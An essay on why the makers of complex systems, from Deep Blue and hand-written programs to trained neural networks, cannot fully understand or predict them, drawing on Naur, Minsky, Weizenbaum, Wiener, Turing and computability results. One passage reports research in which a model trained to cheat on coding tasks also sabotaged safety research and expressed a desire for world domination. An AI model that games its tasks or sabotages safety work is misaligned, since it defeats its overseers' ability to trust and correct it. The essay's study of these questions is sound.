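# Why designers cannot fully understand or predict their own complex systems, and the limits of psychological explanation of machines

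## The argument and the terms it uses

People who design a complex system often cannot fully explain what it does or predict what it will do next. Computer scientists and philosophers have discussed this since the first learning programs appeared in the 1950s, and the neural networks behind today's AI assistants have made the discussion more pressing. This limit affects how far anyone can trust a prediction about such a machine, and what people can demand when a machine's decision affects them. Here, "designer" means any person or team that builds a system, including a team that trains an AI model without writing its inner rules.

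The standard example comes from chess. In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost his first game against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue but won the match four games to two. Three weeks later the journalist John Horgan interviewed the machine's builders for Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* and asked whether any of them had ever beaten it. The programmer Joseph Hoane could recall only one win, by his colleague Murray Campbell, the team's best player, and that was against Deep Blue's predecessor. Hoane said any cheap commercial program could easily beat him. The team also couldn't say much about why Deep Blue had chosen a given move, because it searched about 20 billion positions, too many to record and examine, and printed only its main line of play. Rerunning the program might not have explained the move either. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed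 the predecessor, said the parallel search introduced some randomness, so the same program on the same hardware might behave differently in the same position.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, explains why programmers cannot predict the exact moves of a chess program that outplays them without the help of a machine. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A reader of the entry objected that one could find the program's move by working through all its calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but it would take longer than a human lifetime. The argument also allows for partial prediction, since even a weak player can foresee an obvious recapture.

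### Five steps

Cases like Deep Blue suggest a general argument about designers and their machines:

1. Whoever designs a system is best placed to understand it.
2. In complex systems even the designers lose that understanding.
3. They then predict the system through psychological attributions, which are descriptions of a machine in mental terms such as belief, goal, trait or mood.
4. These attributions are crude and explain little.
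5. So demands for transparency cannot rest on an understanding that nobody has.

Each step can be true or false whatever one thinks of the others.

The conclusion depends on step 1, the seemingly obvious claim that designers are best placed to understand their system. If designers no longer understand it, we can conclude that nobody does only if no outsider understands it better than they do. Outsiders sometimes do, at least in part. Before Deep Blue won its May 1997 rematch, IBM brought in grandmasters to play against the machine and pinpoint its weaknesses. Campbell recalled in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that his own knowledge of chess had been less useful than one might think. The grandmasters had not designed the machine, but they could find faults in its play that the team then had to put into words and try to repair.

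The loss of understanding (step 2) is an old theme. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) accepted that engineers might build a machine that works but be unable to describe its operation satisfactorily, because they had used largely experimental methods. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reported that every leading AI lab now has a team whose job is to find out what the lab's own AI is doing. One can still challenge the step by asking exactly what the designers have lost, since Deep Blue's builders knew very well how its search worked.

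A designer who has lost track of the workings also does not have to start talking about beliefs and goals (step 3). The designer can use bookkeeping instead, counting how often the system failed last month and expecting about the same rate next month. Labs usually test a model by giving it a task and watching what it does, which Axios compared to testing a person. This kind of test is compatible with either approach. Some developers do use psychological terms. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at the AI company Anthropic, recommends reasoning about an AI assistant's personality, preferences and intentions to predict how it will act.

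The same three researchers show how someone can accept that designers use psychological descriptions to predict their systems, yet reject the claim in step 4 that these descriptions are poor. They consider psychological reasoning productive but are unsure how complete an account it gives. Step 4 also contains two separate complaints, that the descriptions are crude and that they predict badly. A crude description can still predict well, as "he is in a bad mood" often does, so evidence of successful prediction answers only the second complaint.

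The conclusion about transparency (step 5) moves from what people know to what they may require, and that inference needs its own argument. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic co-founder Amodei, describes a case that counts against this inference. The law requires lenders to be able to explain their mortgage decisions, so the opacity of AI models is a legal obstacle to using them there. (A system is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot follow its relevant workings, so the same system can be opaque to a customer and clear to an engineer.) Lenders have this duty even if nobody understands the models, and they cannot use the models for these decisions until somebody does.

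### Four abilities

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which can refer to any of four abilities:

- knowing how people built the system (for the computer scientist Peter Naur, a matter of grasping the program's rationale as well as having its text);
- predicting what it will do;
- explaining what it did;
- being able to change it as intended.

A thermostat shows that predicting, explaining and controlling a system are different abilities. The example comes from a reader's comment under Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence*, which uses it to make a point about prediction, but it also applies to explanation and control. The engineer who designed the thermostat knows every part of it but cannot say when the heating will come on tonight, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Tomorrow, with a record of the temperatures, she can explain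 why it came on at three. A tenant who has never opened the case can predict that the room will stay near 20 degrees, and can make it 22 by turning the dial, but cannot explain how either happens. If the landlord locks the dial, the engineer can still explain every click over the telephone, but neither she nor the tenant can change the setting.

Deep Blue's builders had these abilities to very different degrees. They knew how they had built the machine but could not predict its moves. They could give only a thin explanation of a move, based on the single line that the machine had printed. They were better at changing the machine. Between the two matches they roughly doubled its speed and added circuits that recognised more patterns on the board, and they could often repair a weakness that a grandmaster had found. But being able to edit a program does not ensure that its builders can change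 it as intended. Some weaknesses were hard to fix because part of the program sat on a chip, and during the 1996 match the builders hardly touched the program because they had no time to test a change thoroughly.

Predicting a system's steps is also different from predicting its outcome. Yudkowsky describes a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a strange city. The visitor cannot predict the turns, but he is confident they will arrive because he knows where his friend wants to go and trusts him to find the way. Similarly, a programmer may expect a chess program to win without knowing how it will do so. This confidence usually comes from a record of past success, and it can be misplaced. Before the last game of the 1997 match, Campbell still expected it to end in a draw overall.

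### Three stances

The usual terms for ways of predicting a machine come from the philosopher Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which uses a chess computer as its example. Taking the physical stance means predicting a thing from its physical state and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means predicting it from its design, assuming that each part works as designed. Taking the intentional stance means ascribing beliefs and goals to it and predicting that it will do what is rational given them.

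Someone who says that the computer will not answer because it is unplugged is using the physical stance. A programmer who traces the instructions to find the next move is using the design stance. An opponent who looks for the strongest reply and expects the computer to play it is using the intentional stance. The opponent relies on the rationality assumption, which is that a system does what best serves its goals, given its information. Psychological attribution is broader than the intentional stance, because calling a machine moody or sarcastic describes it in mental terms without working out what would be rational for it to do.

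Dennett held that the best chess computers of 1971 had already become too complex for their own designers to view from the design stance. A few pages later he assigned that stance to the person who redesigns the machine. The two remarks are compatible because they concern different abilities. Knowledge of the design can be far too unwieldy for working out the machine's next move and still be what an engineer needs to improve the program.

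### Written programs and trained networks

People wrote most of Deep Blue's program by hand. According to Campbell, the machine learning of the day was too primitive to help much, so the team worked out the methods of search and evaluation themselves. Programmers write ordinary software entirely this way. Amodei observes that a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer specifically added that function. With a neural network, people choose the architecture (how many units it has and how they connect), the data it learns from, and the training objective, the measure of success that training is meant to improve. They do not choose the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network does with any input. These start at more or less arbitrary values. The training procedure runs examples through the network, scores the output against the objective, and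 shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After a very large number of these corrections, the network performs well.

An early program shows the division of labour in miniature. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that looked a few moves ahead and rated the positions it reached with a sum of the form

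score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures some feature of the board, and each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts and whether it counts for or against. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, a sense of direction and a list of features that he thought might matter. The program had to learn the signs and sizes of the weights. He reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it with 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel himself specified that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if that sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and would learn only to get better at that.

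Samuel could at least interpret his result, because each weight belonged to a named feature. In a modern network, very few individual weights mean anything to a person. Amodei compares the makers of such systems to gardeners, who choose the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Researchers can also change a model deliberately without understanding most of its workings. Anthropic's researchers found the internal pattern that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models and amplified it, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

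### From language model to assistant

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. During pretraining, it receives passages from books, news articles, code and web forums, and training adjusts its weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. Good predictions require more than grammar. The model needs some grasp of how to multiply in order to continue a worked multiplication, and some representation of what the characters want in order to continue a story. Even before post-training, developers can turn the model into a rough assistant by giving it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and having it fill in the Assistant's part. Post-training then adjusts the weights further to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

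Post-training is meant to change a system in particular ways, but it can change more than intended. In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic report that a model trained to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. They propose that the training altered the model's picture of what sort of character the Assistant is. Such a character, with stable traits that show in conversation, is called a persona, and they insist on distinguishing it from the network that produces it. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but that attributing them to the Assistant is as sensible as discussing what a character in a novel wants.

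## What the makers of a system know, and how they lose it

In 1710 Giambattista Vico, a philosopher in Naples, argued that we can fully know only what we ourselves have made. He thought that mathematics is certain because people construct its objects, and that only God fully understands nature because God made it. Vico later extended the principle to laws and customs, which people also made. A computer program seems an ideal example of something its makers can fully know, since people choose every line of it.

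*Programming as Theory Building* (Peter Naur, 1985) is the most detailed account of what the makers of software know. Naur held that the main product of programming is the knowledge that programmers build up as they work, which he called a theory, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. His account supports the view that makers have a privileged understanding of their system, but it also implies that this understanding can be lost when they leave, because it exists only in their heads.

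### A programmer's theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone may fish well or tell good jokes without being able to explain how. The theory doesn't have to be scientific, and Naur's everyday examples include planning where to put furniture.

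He credited a programmer who holds a program's theory with three abilities:

- She can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with. For each piece of the text she can name the activity it matches, and for any activity she can say how the program handles it, or that it doesn't.
- She can say why each part of the program is as it is. She may appeal to design rules or compare alternatives, but the decision that a certain rule is relevant here rests in the end on her own judgement.
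- She can respond constructively when somebody wants the program to do something new, because she sees which of its existing facilities the new demand resembles.

Suppose a library's lending program lets readers reserve books, and the library wants its branches to borrow from one another. A programmer with the theory may see that the program can treat a branch as another reader and make the change in a few lines, while a programmer without it may build a separate set of records for branches. Both versions work at first, but the second has two ways of keeping track of a book, and every later change has to allow for both.

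These abilities cover knowing how people built a system, explaining what it does and changing it as intended. They don't include predicting what it will do, so a programmer can fully grasp the theory of a program and still not know what it will print tomorrow.

Naur based his view on two cases that he knew from his own experience or from people involved. In one, a group of programmers, A, had written a compiler (a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine) that worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. Under a contract, group B received the annotated program text, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B sent its plans for the extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, it had ignored facilities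 that were part of the compiler's structure and were discussed at length in the documentation. Instead, it proposed patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing design.

Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the new compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many different kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

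The other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. Its producer adapted each copy to the customer's sensors and displays. The programmers who installed the system and diagnosed its faults relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text. They couldn't think of any further documentation that would have helped. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, yet they regularly got into difficulties. The first group traced these difficulties to a poor understanding of the existing documents and cleared them up easily.

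Two anecdotes are weak evidence for a general view of programming. Naur himself complained that nobody seemed to have done a satisfactory study of whether programming methods work, and nobody had tested his own view by experiment either. It is also unclear from these cases where the insiders' advantage came from. Naur stressed that the fault-finders had worked on the system full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. Long, continuous contact may therefore matter more than authorship. If so, a maintainer who did not write a program can come to know it better than an author who moved to another project years ago, and "maker" in step 1 of the argument should mean whoever has stayed with the system.

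### Why documents are not enough

Group B had plenty of documentation. Naur argued that more would not have helped, because a programmer who modifies a program has to recognise that a new demand resembles something the program already does. People can't reduce that kind of recognition to criteria, any more than they can write down how they recognise a face, a tune or the taste of a wine. If that is right, no set of written rules can replace it.

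He compared this with Newton's mechanics. A student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration doesn't yet have the theory. She also has to see that the law applies to both a pendulum and a planet, and to recognise further cases when she meets them. Rules for applying the law can't give her this ability. People follow rules more or less intelligently, so if intelligence consisted in following rules, following them intelligently would require further rules, and so on without end.

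This argument is convincing against the idea that documents are enough by themselves, but weaker against the idea that a skilled reader could use them to rebuild the theory. Physics students learn to recognise new cases partly from books, although they also solve problems with a teacher supervising, the kind of training Naur recommended for programmers. Naur wasn't quite consistent. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone, but then described such attempts as costly and likely to produce a different theory, a milder claim that fits his evidence better.

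Naur called a program dead once the team that controlled it and held its theory had broken up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, so the loss can go unnoticed until somebody asks for a change and no one can respond intelligently. Naur advised a new team in this position to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more than reviving the program and possibly less. To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work alongside people who already hold its theory, much as a music student learns an instrument by playing under supervision. An employer who treats programmers as easily replaceable will therefore lose the theory, which is not in the company's files.

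### Patches by many hands

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, described programmers who lose a program's theory while they are still working on it, without any staff turnover. In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, Minsky (1967) argued against the popular belief that a computer can do only what its programmer has told it to do. He thought programs were flexible and saw their freedom from exact plans as an advantage.

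Even an orderly program may contain parts whose interaction its author can't foresee. Minsky gave the example of a question-answering program by Bertram Raphael that used what it had stored from earlier sentences to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". After a user told it that a chain is part of a bicycle, it interpreted "the power-saw has a chain" as a statement about parts. After the user added that John owns a chain, the program could no longer classify "the cuckoo-clock has a chain" and asked for a rephrasing. Minsky compared this procedure to a court that weighs evidence when a difficulty comes up. In a large program with many such courts, each able to call on others, the programmer has written the rules for these appeals but has only a sketchy idea of when one court will call another.

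Patches make the difficulty worse. Minsky's example came from Warren Teitelman's work on a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries. Teitelman's first program searched through possible crossings, but the missionaries got eaten. He then typed in advice for the procedure that measured progress, which was to give up on any move that left missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first. A programmer could add such advice without knowing much about how the procedure worked or what earlier advice already affected it.

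Teitelman's rule is correct because the puzzle has as many missionaries as cannibals, so if missionaries outnumber cannibals on one bank, they are outnumbered on the other. The rule itself doesn't include this reason. If a colleague later adapts the program to four missionaries and three cannibals, the rule will reject harmless positions, such as two missionaries and one cannibal on one bank with two of each on the other. A colleague who doesn't know why the rule was correct will have no reason to suspect it.

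Minsky wrote that if someone gets eaten despite the advice, the programmer can either understand the whole program thoroughly and fix it, or guess what went wrong and add another piece of advice. Adding advice is quicker. But as partly understood patches improve the program, the programmer loses track of its details and "begins to hope instead of know". He ends up watching the program as if it were an individual whose behaviour he can't predict. This is how the designer in step 3 of the argument comes to treat a machine psychologically, and in Minsky's account it happens with a program people wrote entirely by hand.

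Minsky said that programmers had already lost track of some big programs, though he didn't name any. He expected the problem to grow once several people could work on one program from separate consoles. Each would test it on different examples and insert advice independently, and none of them would understand it all. He used this to answer the claim that a program only does what its programmer told it to do: "There isn't any one programmer." The program might get better, or it might get worse with no one able to repair it.

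Five years later Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become a critic of his own field, wrote in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) that the predicted loss of understanding had already happened. He described gigantic systems that teams had built over many years, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam and ran war games in the Pentagon. By the time people began to use and depend on such a system, most of its original programmers had left or turned to other work, so no person or small team could understand its inner workings. He argued that organisations then make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and that they can't change those rules because any substantial modification is likely to stop the system from working at all. He gave no details of the military systems, so readers have to take his account of them on trust. He also gave a more ordinary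 example, the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but nobody could substantially change or do without.

Weizenbaum (1975) described the same loss in a single programmer who never leaves. This programmer builds without a plan and fixes each failure only enough to make the visible trouble disappear. There is no theory of the whole system, so he can discover how its parts affect one another only piecemeal, by experiment. He spends part of his time at the console adding features and the rest trying to explain why what he has already built misbehaves.

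Programmers often know that a patch is a poor repair. Rosenberg (1980) explained why they go on patching in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT. Managers want a low price and a short production time, and users want the system running again quickly. Even without this pressure, programmers have a psychological reason to patch, because finding a fault is interesting but restructuring the program afterwards is tedious. A difficult fault often gives the programmer an insight that would have changed the design if it had come earlier, but by then the system is in use and few organisations will pay for a redesign.

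Weizenbaum contrasted these patchworks with two other large systems, Dendral, a program for chemistry, and Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. If a user believes that one of Mathlab's results is wrong, and the cause is not a programming error, she disagrees with a specific mathematical theory that she can look up. With a patchwork, she has no such theory to consult. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine its human author and disagree with that author. Weizenbaum thought that systems like those in the Pentagon have no authors in that sense, and so no one takes responsibility for their output.

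Naur and Weizenbaum use "theory" for nearly opposite things. Naur means unwritten knowledge in the heads of a team, while Weizenbaum means a body of explicit principles that anyone can study. A mathematics program can have both. Its maintainers need Naur's kind to extend it, but users can check its answers with only Weizenbaum's kind, even after the maintainers leave.

### Understanding that comes too late

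In the cases so far, people lost knowledge they once had because they forgot it, left, or patched the system until what they knew was out of date. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described a danger that exists even when no knowledge is lost. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may, in principle, be able to build only machines whose behaviour they can eventually comprehend. But he added that comprehending a machine may take far longer than the machine takes to act, and even longer than any given number of years or generations. Criticism of the machine may then come long after it could have had any effect.

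Wiener compared the designer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand up because they no longer send back information about his body's position. In the same way, a designer may have a working off-switch and not know until too late that he should use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could understand the factory's programming perfectly and still lack timely information about where it is leading, so the example supports Wiener's point about timing better than it supports the idea that machines are hard to understand.

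Wiener described game-playing programs that learn by periodically reviewing the record of past games and working out which weighting of the factors would have corresponded best to winning. Because such machines could already beat their programmers at checkers, he concluded that their makers do not have completely effective control over them, and that this kind of automatic programming deprives the designer of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He worried most about a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the game's rules for victory didn't match what a country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

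Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, disagreed in a reply published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage from it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

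Wiener had begun his article by rejecting the assumption that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, which appears to contradict Samuel. Much of the conflict goes away if we separate where a machine's behaviour comes from and who knows what it will be. Samuel was right about the origin, because his program's strategy came only from his rules, his list of features and the games it went through. But he did not choose the weights the program arrived at, and he could not have written them down beforehand. A "subsidiary intention" that a machine derives by a million steps of arithmetic may follow strictly from the programmer's instructions without ever having been in the programmer's mind, and Wiener's warning about timing required only that.

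Samuel never changed his opinion of Wiener's fears. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier, more cheerful paper by Wiener and wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought the computer's large contribution to human progress had shown those fears to be mostly unjustified. This judgement concerns how much harm computers had done by 1981 and does not address the claim that a designer may understand a fast or learning machine too late.

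Ten years before this exchange, Turing had answered an older form of Samuel's position. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed, that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing noticed that people often add the word "only" to her sentence, so that it means a machine can do nothing else. He also answered the variant that a machine can never surprise us, replying that machines surprised him very often, largely because he didn't calculate carefully enough what to expect of them. He might assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be astonished by the result.

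Turing traced the belief that machines can't surprise us to a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to make. The mistake is to assume that as soon as a mind knows a fact, it knows all the consequences of that fact. On that assumption, whoever wrote the rules already knows everything that follows from them, and Samuel's claim about what went into the machine would be enough to establish what its programmer knows. Without that assumption, the programmer knows only the consequences that somebody has worked out.

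### Why training differs from patching

Turing expected the consequences of a machine's rules to be especially hard to foresee if the machine could learn. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. In ordinary computing, he wrote, the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment, and manages this only with a struggle. The teacher of a learning machine gives up that aim, and Turing thought the teacher would know least about the machine's internal state during the later education of a machine whose initial design was already well tested.

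Turing thought some readers would find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, since a machine's rules of operation are supposed to fix how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules stay the same, and that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. He suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution, presumably because it changes much less often than the laws made under it. In a modern neural network, the training procedure and the way the units compute stay fixed while the weights change. Designers write only the fixed parts, and those are the only parts they know well.

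Turing also gave a reason why successful teaching doesn't show the teacher how the pupil works. He described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and thought that very many forms would probably do so. When the pupil performs well, the teacher learns that the search has found one of them, but not which one. If the teacher communicates only by reward and punishment, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. That is too little to convey a detailed method, so the pupil's method has to come from somewhere else, and the teacher may never see it.

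This makes training different in kind from the patching that Minsky described. Programmers had a reason for each patch, even if it was a poor one, and an investigator could in principle track them all down and ask. The people who worked on a neural network could explain why they chose its architecture, data and training objective, but none of them had a reason for any particular weight.

In Naur's account, a programmer with a theory of her program can say what aspect of the world a piece of the text matches, justify each part, and see where a new demand fits into the existing structure. The people who train a network generally can't say what aspect of the world a weight matches. They can say that a weight has its value because small corrections during training moved it there, but that is true of every weight, so it doesn't explain why this one differs from its neighbour. When they want new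 behaviour, they usually train the network further without knowing where in the weights the change will go, and they sometimes get changes they didn't ask for.

Samuel's checkers player falls between the two, because it learned the weights but Samuel chose the features they applied to. How much of a theory designers have therefore depends on how much they leave to training.

Step 2 of the argument is misleading for trained networks because it describes a loss. Designers of a patchwork lose a theory that they or their colleagues once had, at least in pieces, whereas designers of a network know how they trained it but never had a theory of what training produced. The remedies for a patchwork are to keep the team together, to bring in newcomers while experienced members are still there, and if necessary to rewrite the program. None of these supplies a theory of the weights, which interpretability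 researchers have to build for the first time by studying the finished network. Vico would probably have grouped such a network with nature rather than geometry, since people arrange the conditions for it but don't construct the result piece by piece.

### What outsiders can learn

Physiologists know a great deal about how the heart works without having made one, so a system that its makers don't understand may still be intelligible to somebody else. Naur's evidence only partly counts against this view. The site programmers in his second case had documents, guidance and daily experience of the monitoring system, and still needed the producer's staff to diagnose faults. But diagnosing faults is where Naur's kind of theory is most useful.

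Rosenberg argued that a system's incomprehensibility depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose, so it isn't a property of the system in the way that colour is a property of an orange. A reservation clerk may find an airline's booking system clear while an analyst who has to modify it can make no sense of it. Rosenberg's main example of a large but understandable system was MACSYMA, a program that solves problems in integral calculus. Most of its users knew nothing about its code, but they knew what a correct integral looks like and could catch its mistakes. They had a global understanding of the system's purpose and general method but did not know the local details, so a user who caught an error by checking the calculus still had no idea which lines of code to repair.

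Opponents of a game-playing machine can also learn how to beat it, which its makers may not know. Wiener noted that an opponent can't help forming a view of a machine's "chess personality", and that a machine with fixed weightings will seem rigid. A player who finds a trick that beats such a machine can use it again. Once the machine learns from its past games, the trick may stop working, so the opponent's knowledge goes out of date, unlike knowledge of integrals. Watching a machine's behaviour has limits even when the machine doesn't change, as Turing suggested when he defied anyone to work out a small program of his from its replies.

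A studio normally sells a video game as machine instructions and keeps the source code its programmers wrote. Hobbyists have long tried to recover the source code by working backwards from those instructions. The task suits AI agents because they can automatically check the rebuilt code against the original game.

That check is strong evidence that the rebuilt text works, but much weaker evidence that anyone has recovered what Naur meant by the theory. Different source texts can produce the same behaviour, and some express the original design while others obscure it. The finished program usually lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they gave to its parts, and it never contained the alternatives they considered and rejected. A rebuilt text can pass every comparison with the original even if nobody involved could say why the designers chose the rate at which a falling character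 accelerates. One could test for the theory by asking the rebuilders to add something new, such as a second player or a different kind of level, and seeing whether they can tell where it belongs in the program.

Volunteers who rebuilt a game by hand had to puzzle over each routine and argue about its purpose, so after some years they probably had a theory of the game, though perhaps not the designers' theory. If an AI agent does the same job overnight, its user may end up with the code but no theory of the game.

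A developer who asks an AI model for new code and accepts it once the tests pass is in a similar position, except that she is supposed to be the maker. Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* gives a reason to think she has missed something. He compared programming to writing in a passage that his grandchild Natalie, a programmer and blogger, quotes at length. A writer puts down the word "because" and discovers that she doesn't know why. A programmer finds the holes in her understanding in the same way, and the computer is a stricter test than a reader, since eloquence has no effect on it. People therefore often write programs to understand a problem, not because they already understand it. Natalie concludes that programmers who have a language model write their code skip the work that would have taught them its logic, and that the code they get is at best a stopgap.

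Weizenbaum's book also contains a reply to this. He pointed out that understanding is always understanding at a particular level, and that everyone relies on procedures whose details they neither know nor need to know. An actuary uses mathematics whose foundations she has never studied, and programmers used routines written by strangers long before AI models wrote any. A developer who knows exactly what a generated routine should do, and where it fits, may have lost no more understanding than those programmers did. Her position is worse if the model's output also determined how the problem was divided into routines, because that division is a large part of what Naur called the theory of a program. Group B could at least send its plans to group A and hear within moments that they would ruin the design. If the design came from a model, nobody can fill group A's role unless the developer works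 through the code until she can explain, justify and extend it herself.

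## Why having the whole program does not make behaviour predictable

A designer who has no theory of her system may still have every line of its program or every weight of its network, which is in principle enough to predict its behaviour. A digital computer moves in distinct steps, and Turing observed that anyone who knows its present state, its inputs and the rules that take it from one state to the next can calculate what it will do. He compared this to Laplace's idea that a complete description of the universe at one moment would reveal its whole future, but he thought prediction was more practicable for a computer. In the universe, displacing one electron slightly might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. The machines Turing had in mind do not magnify small errors in this way.

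Several obstacles make it hard to turn this principle into a useful prediction. Some are only a matter of limited resources, some are mathematically proven, and some rest on unproved assumptions, though people often confuse them. An outsider who sees only a system's replies also has difficulties that its designer does not.

### Working it out by hand

To produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, a language model with 100 billion weights uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or about 200 billion operations in total. A person who did one operation a second, day and night, would need over 6,000 years to find the next token and about three million years for a reply of 500 tokens.

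Nobody can predict a language model's output unaided, but a computer can do the same arithmetic in a fraction of a second, so a designer can find out how the model will answer a question by asking a copy. This lets her predict the answer without understanding the model, but only for that exact question. In a long task, she would also need to know in advance what users and websites will send back. Assistants usually choose each token partly at random, so the copy must also make the same random choices.

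Even then, the copy may differ slightly. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe an annual contest between tools that try to prove facts about neural networks. The organisers had to specify the exact version of the software that ran the networks, because different implementations round numbers differently, which can change the verdict in borderline cases. In a language model, such a difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply then continues from that token. Turing's point about errors still holds, but only because a copy that rounds differently is, strictly speaking, a different machine.

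### Watching without the program

Turing also considered an observer who has no access to the program. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. There are about 10¹⁶ such numbers, so trying them all at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years.

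He was answering people who argued that humans can't be machines because nobody can find the laws that govern all their behaviour. He replied that nobody would find the laws of his little program by observation either, even though it certainly had them. He posed this as a challenge and did not prove that every observer would fail.

Cryptographers have since made the challenge precise. A pseudorandom function quickly computes an output from a secret key and an input. An observer without the key can choose inputs and see the outputs, but no efficient procedure lets her distinguish those outputs from random numbers noticeably better than by guessing. She therefore can't predict the output for an untried input either, because a successful prediction would distinguish the function's outputs from random numbers.

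Nobody has proved that such functions exist. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. An observer can quickly check a guess at the key against the answers she has seen so far, so if P equalled NP, she could also quickly find a key that fits. Cryptographers assume she can't, mostly because many able people have tried to break particular functions and failed.

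Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to defeat observers, whereas a language model learns the regularities of human writing in training. The pseudorandom example therefore shows that observation can fail completely even for a short program, but it gives no reason to expect observation to fail for most programs.

Someone who has the whole program may still not know which inputs will produce a particular behaviour. For example, a login program can store a scrambled version of a password and open the account when someone types a text whose scrambled form matches. A person who reads the whole program can tell what it will do with any given text, but if we assume the scrambling is hard to reverse, she can't tell which text opens the account. Similarly, designers of AI systems can see what a system does with a given input, but they often want to know whether any input would make it do something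 harmful.

### What no general method can decide

No method reliably answers such questions for all programs. The basic result is Turing's 1936 proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose somebody had written a program H that could always correctly determine whether a given program would halt on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D halts. When we run D on its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that it halts, and halts if H's answer is that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

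Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, and some programs have it and others don't, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The proof shows that any such method could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine whether a program ever prints the word "fire". To find out whether program P halts on input x, we write a new program Q that runs P on x with all printing switched off and then prints "fire". Q prints "fire" exactly when P halts on x, so checking Q tells us whether P halts. The same construction works for every other program. For a different property, we make Q end by imitating some program that has the property. This works if a program that runs forever without output lacks the property. If such a program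 has it, we use the opposite property instead.

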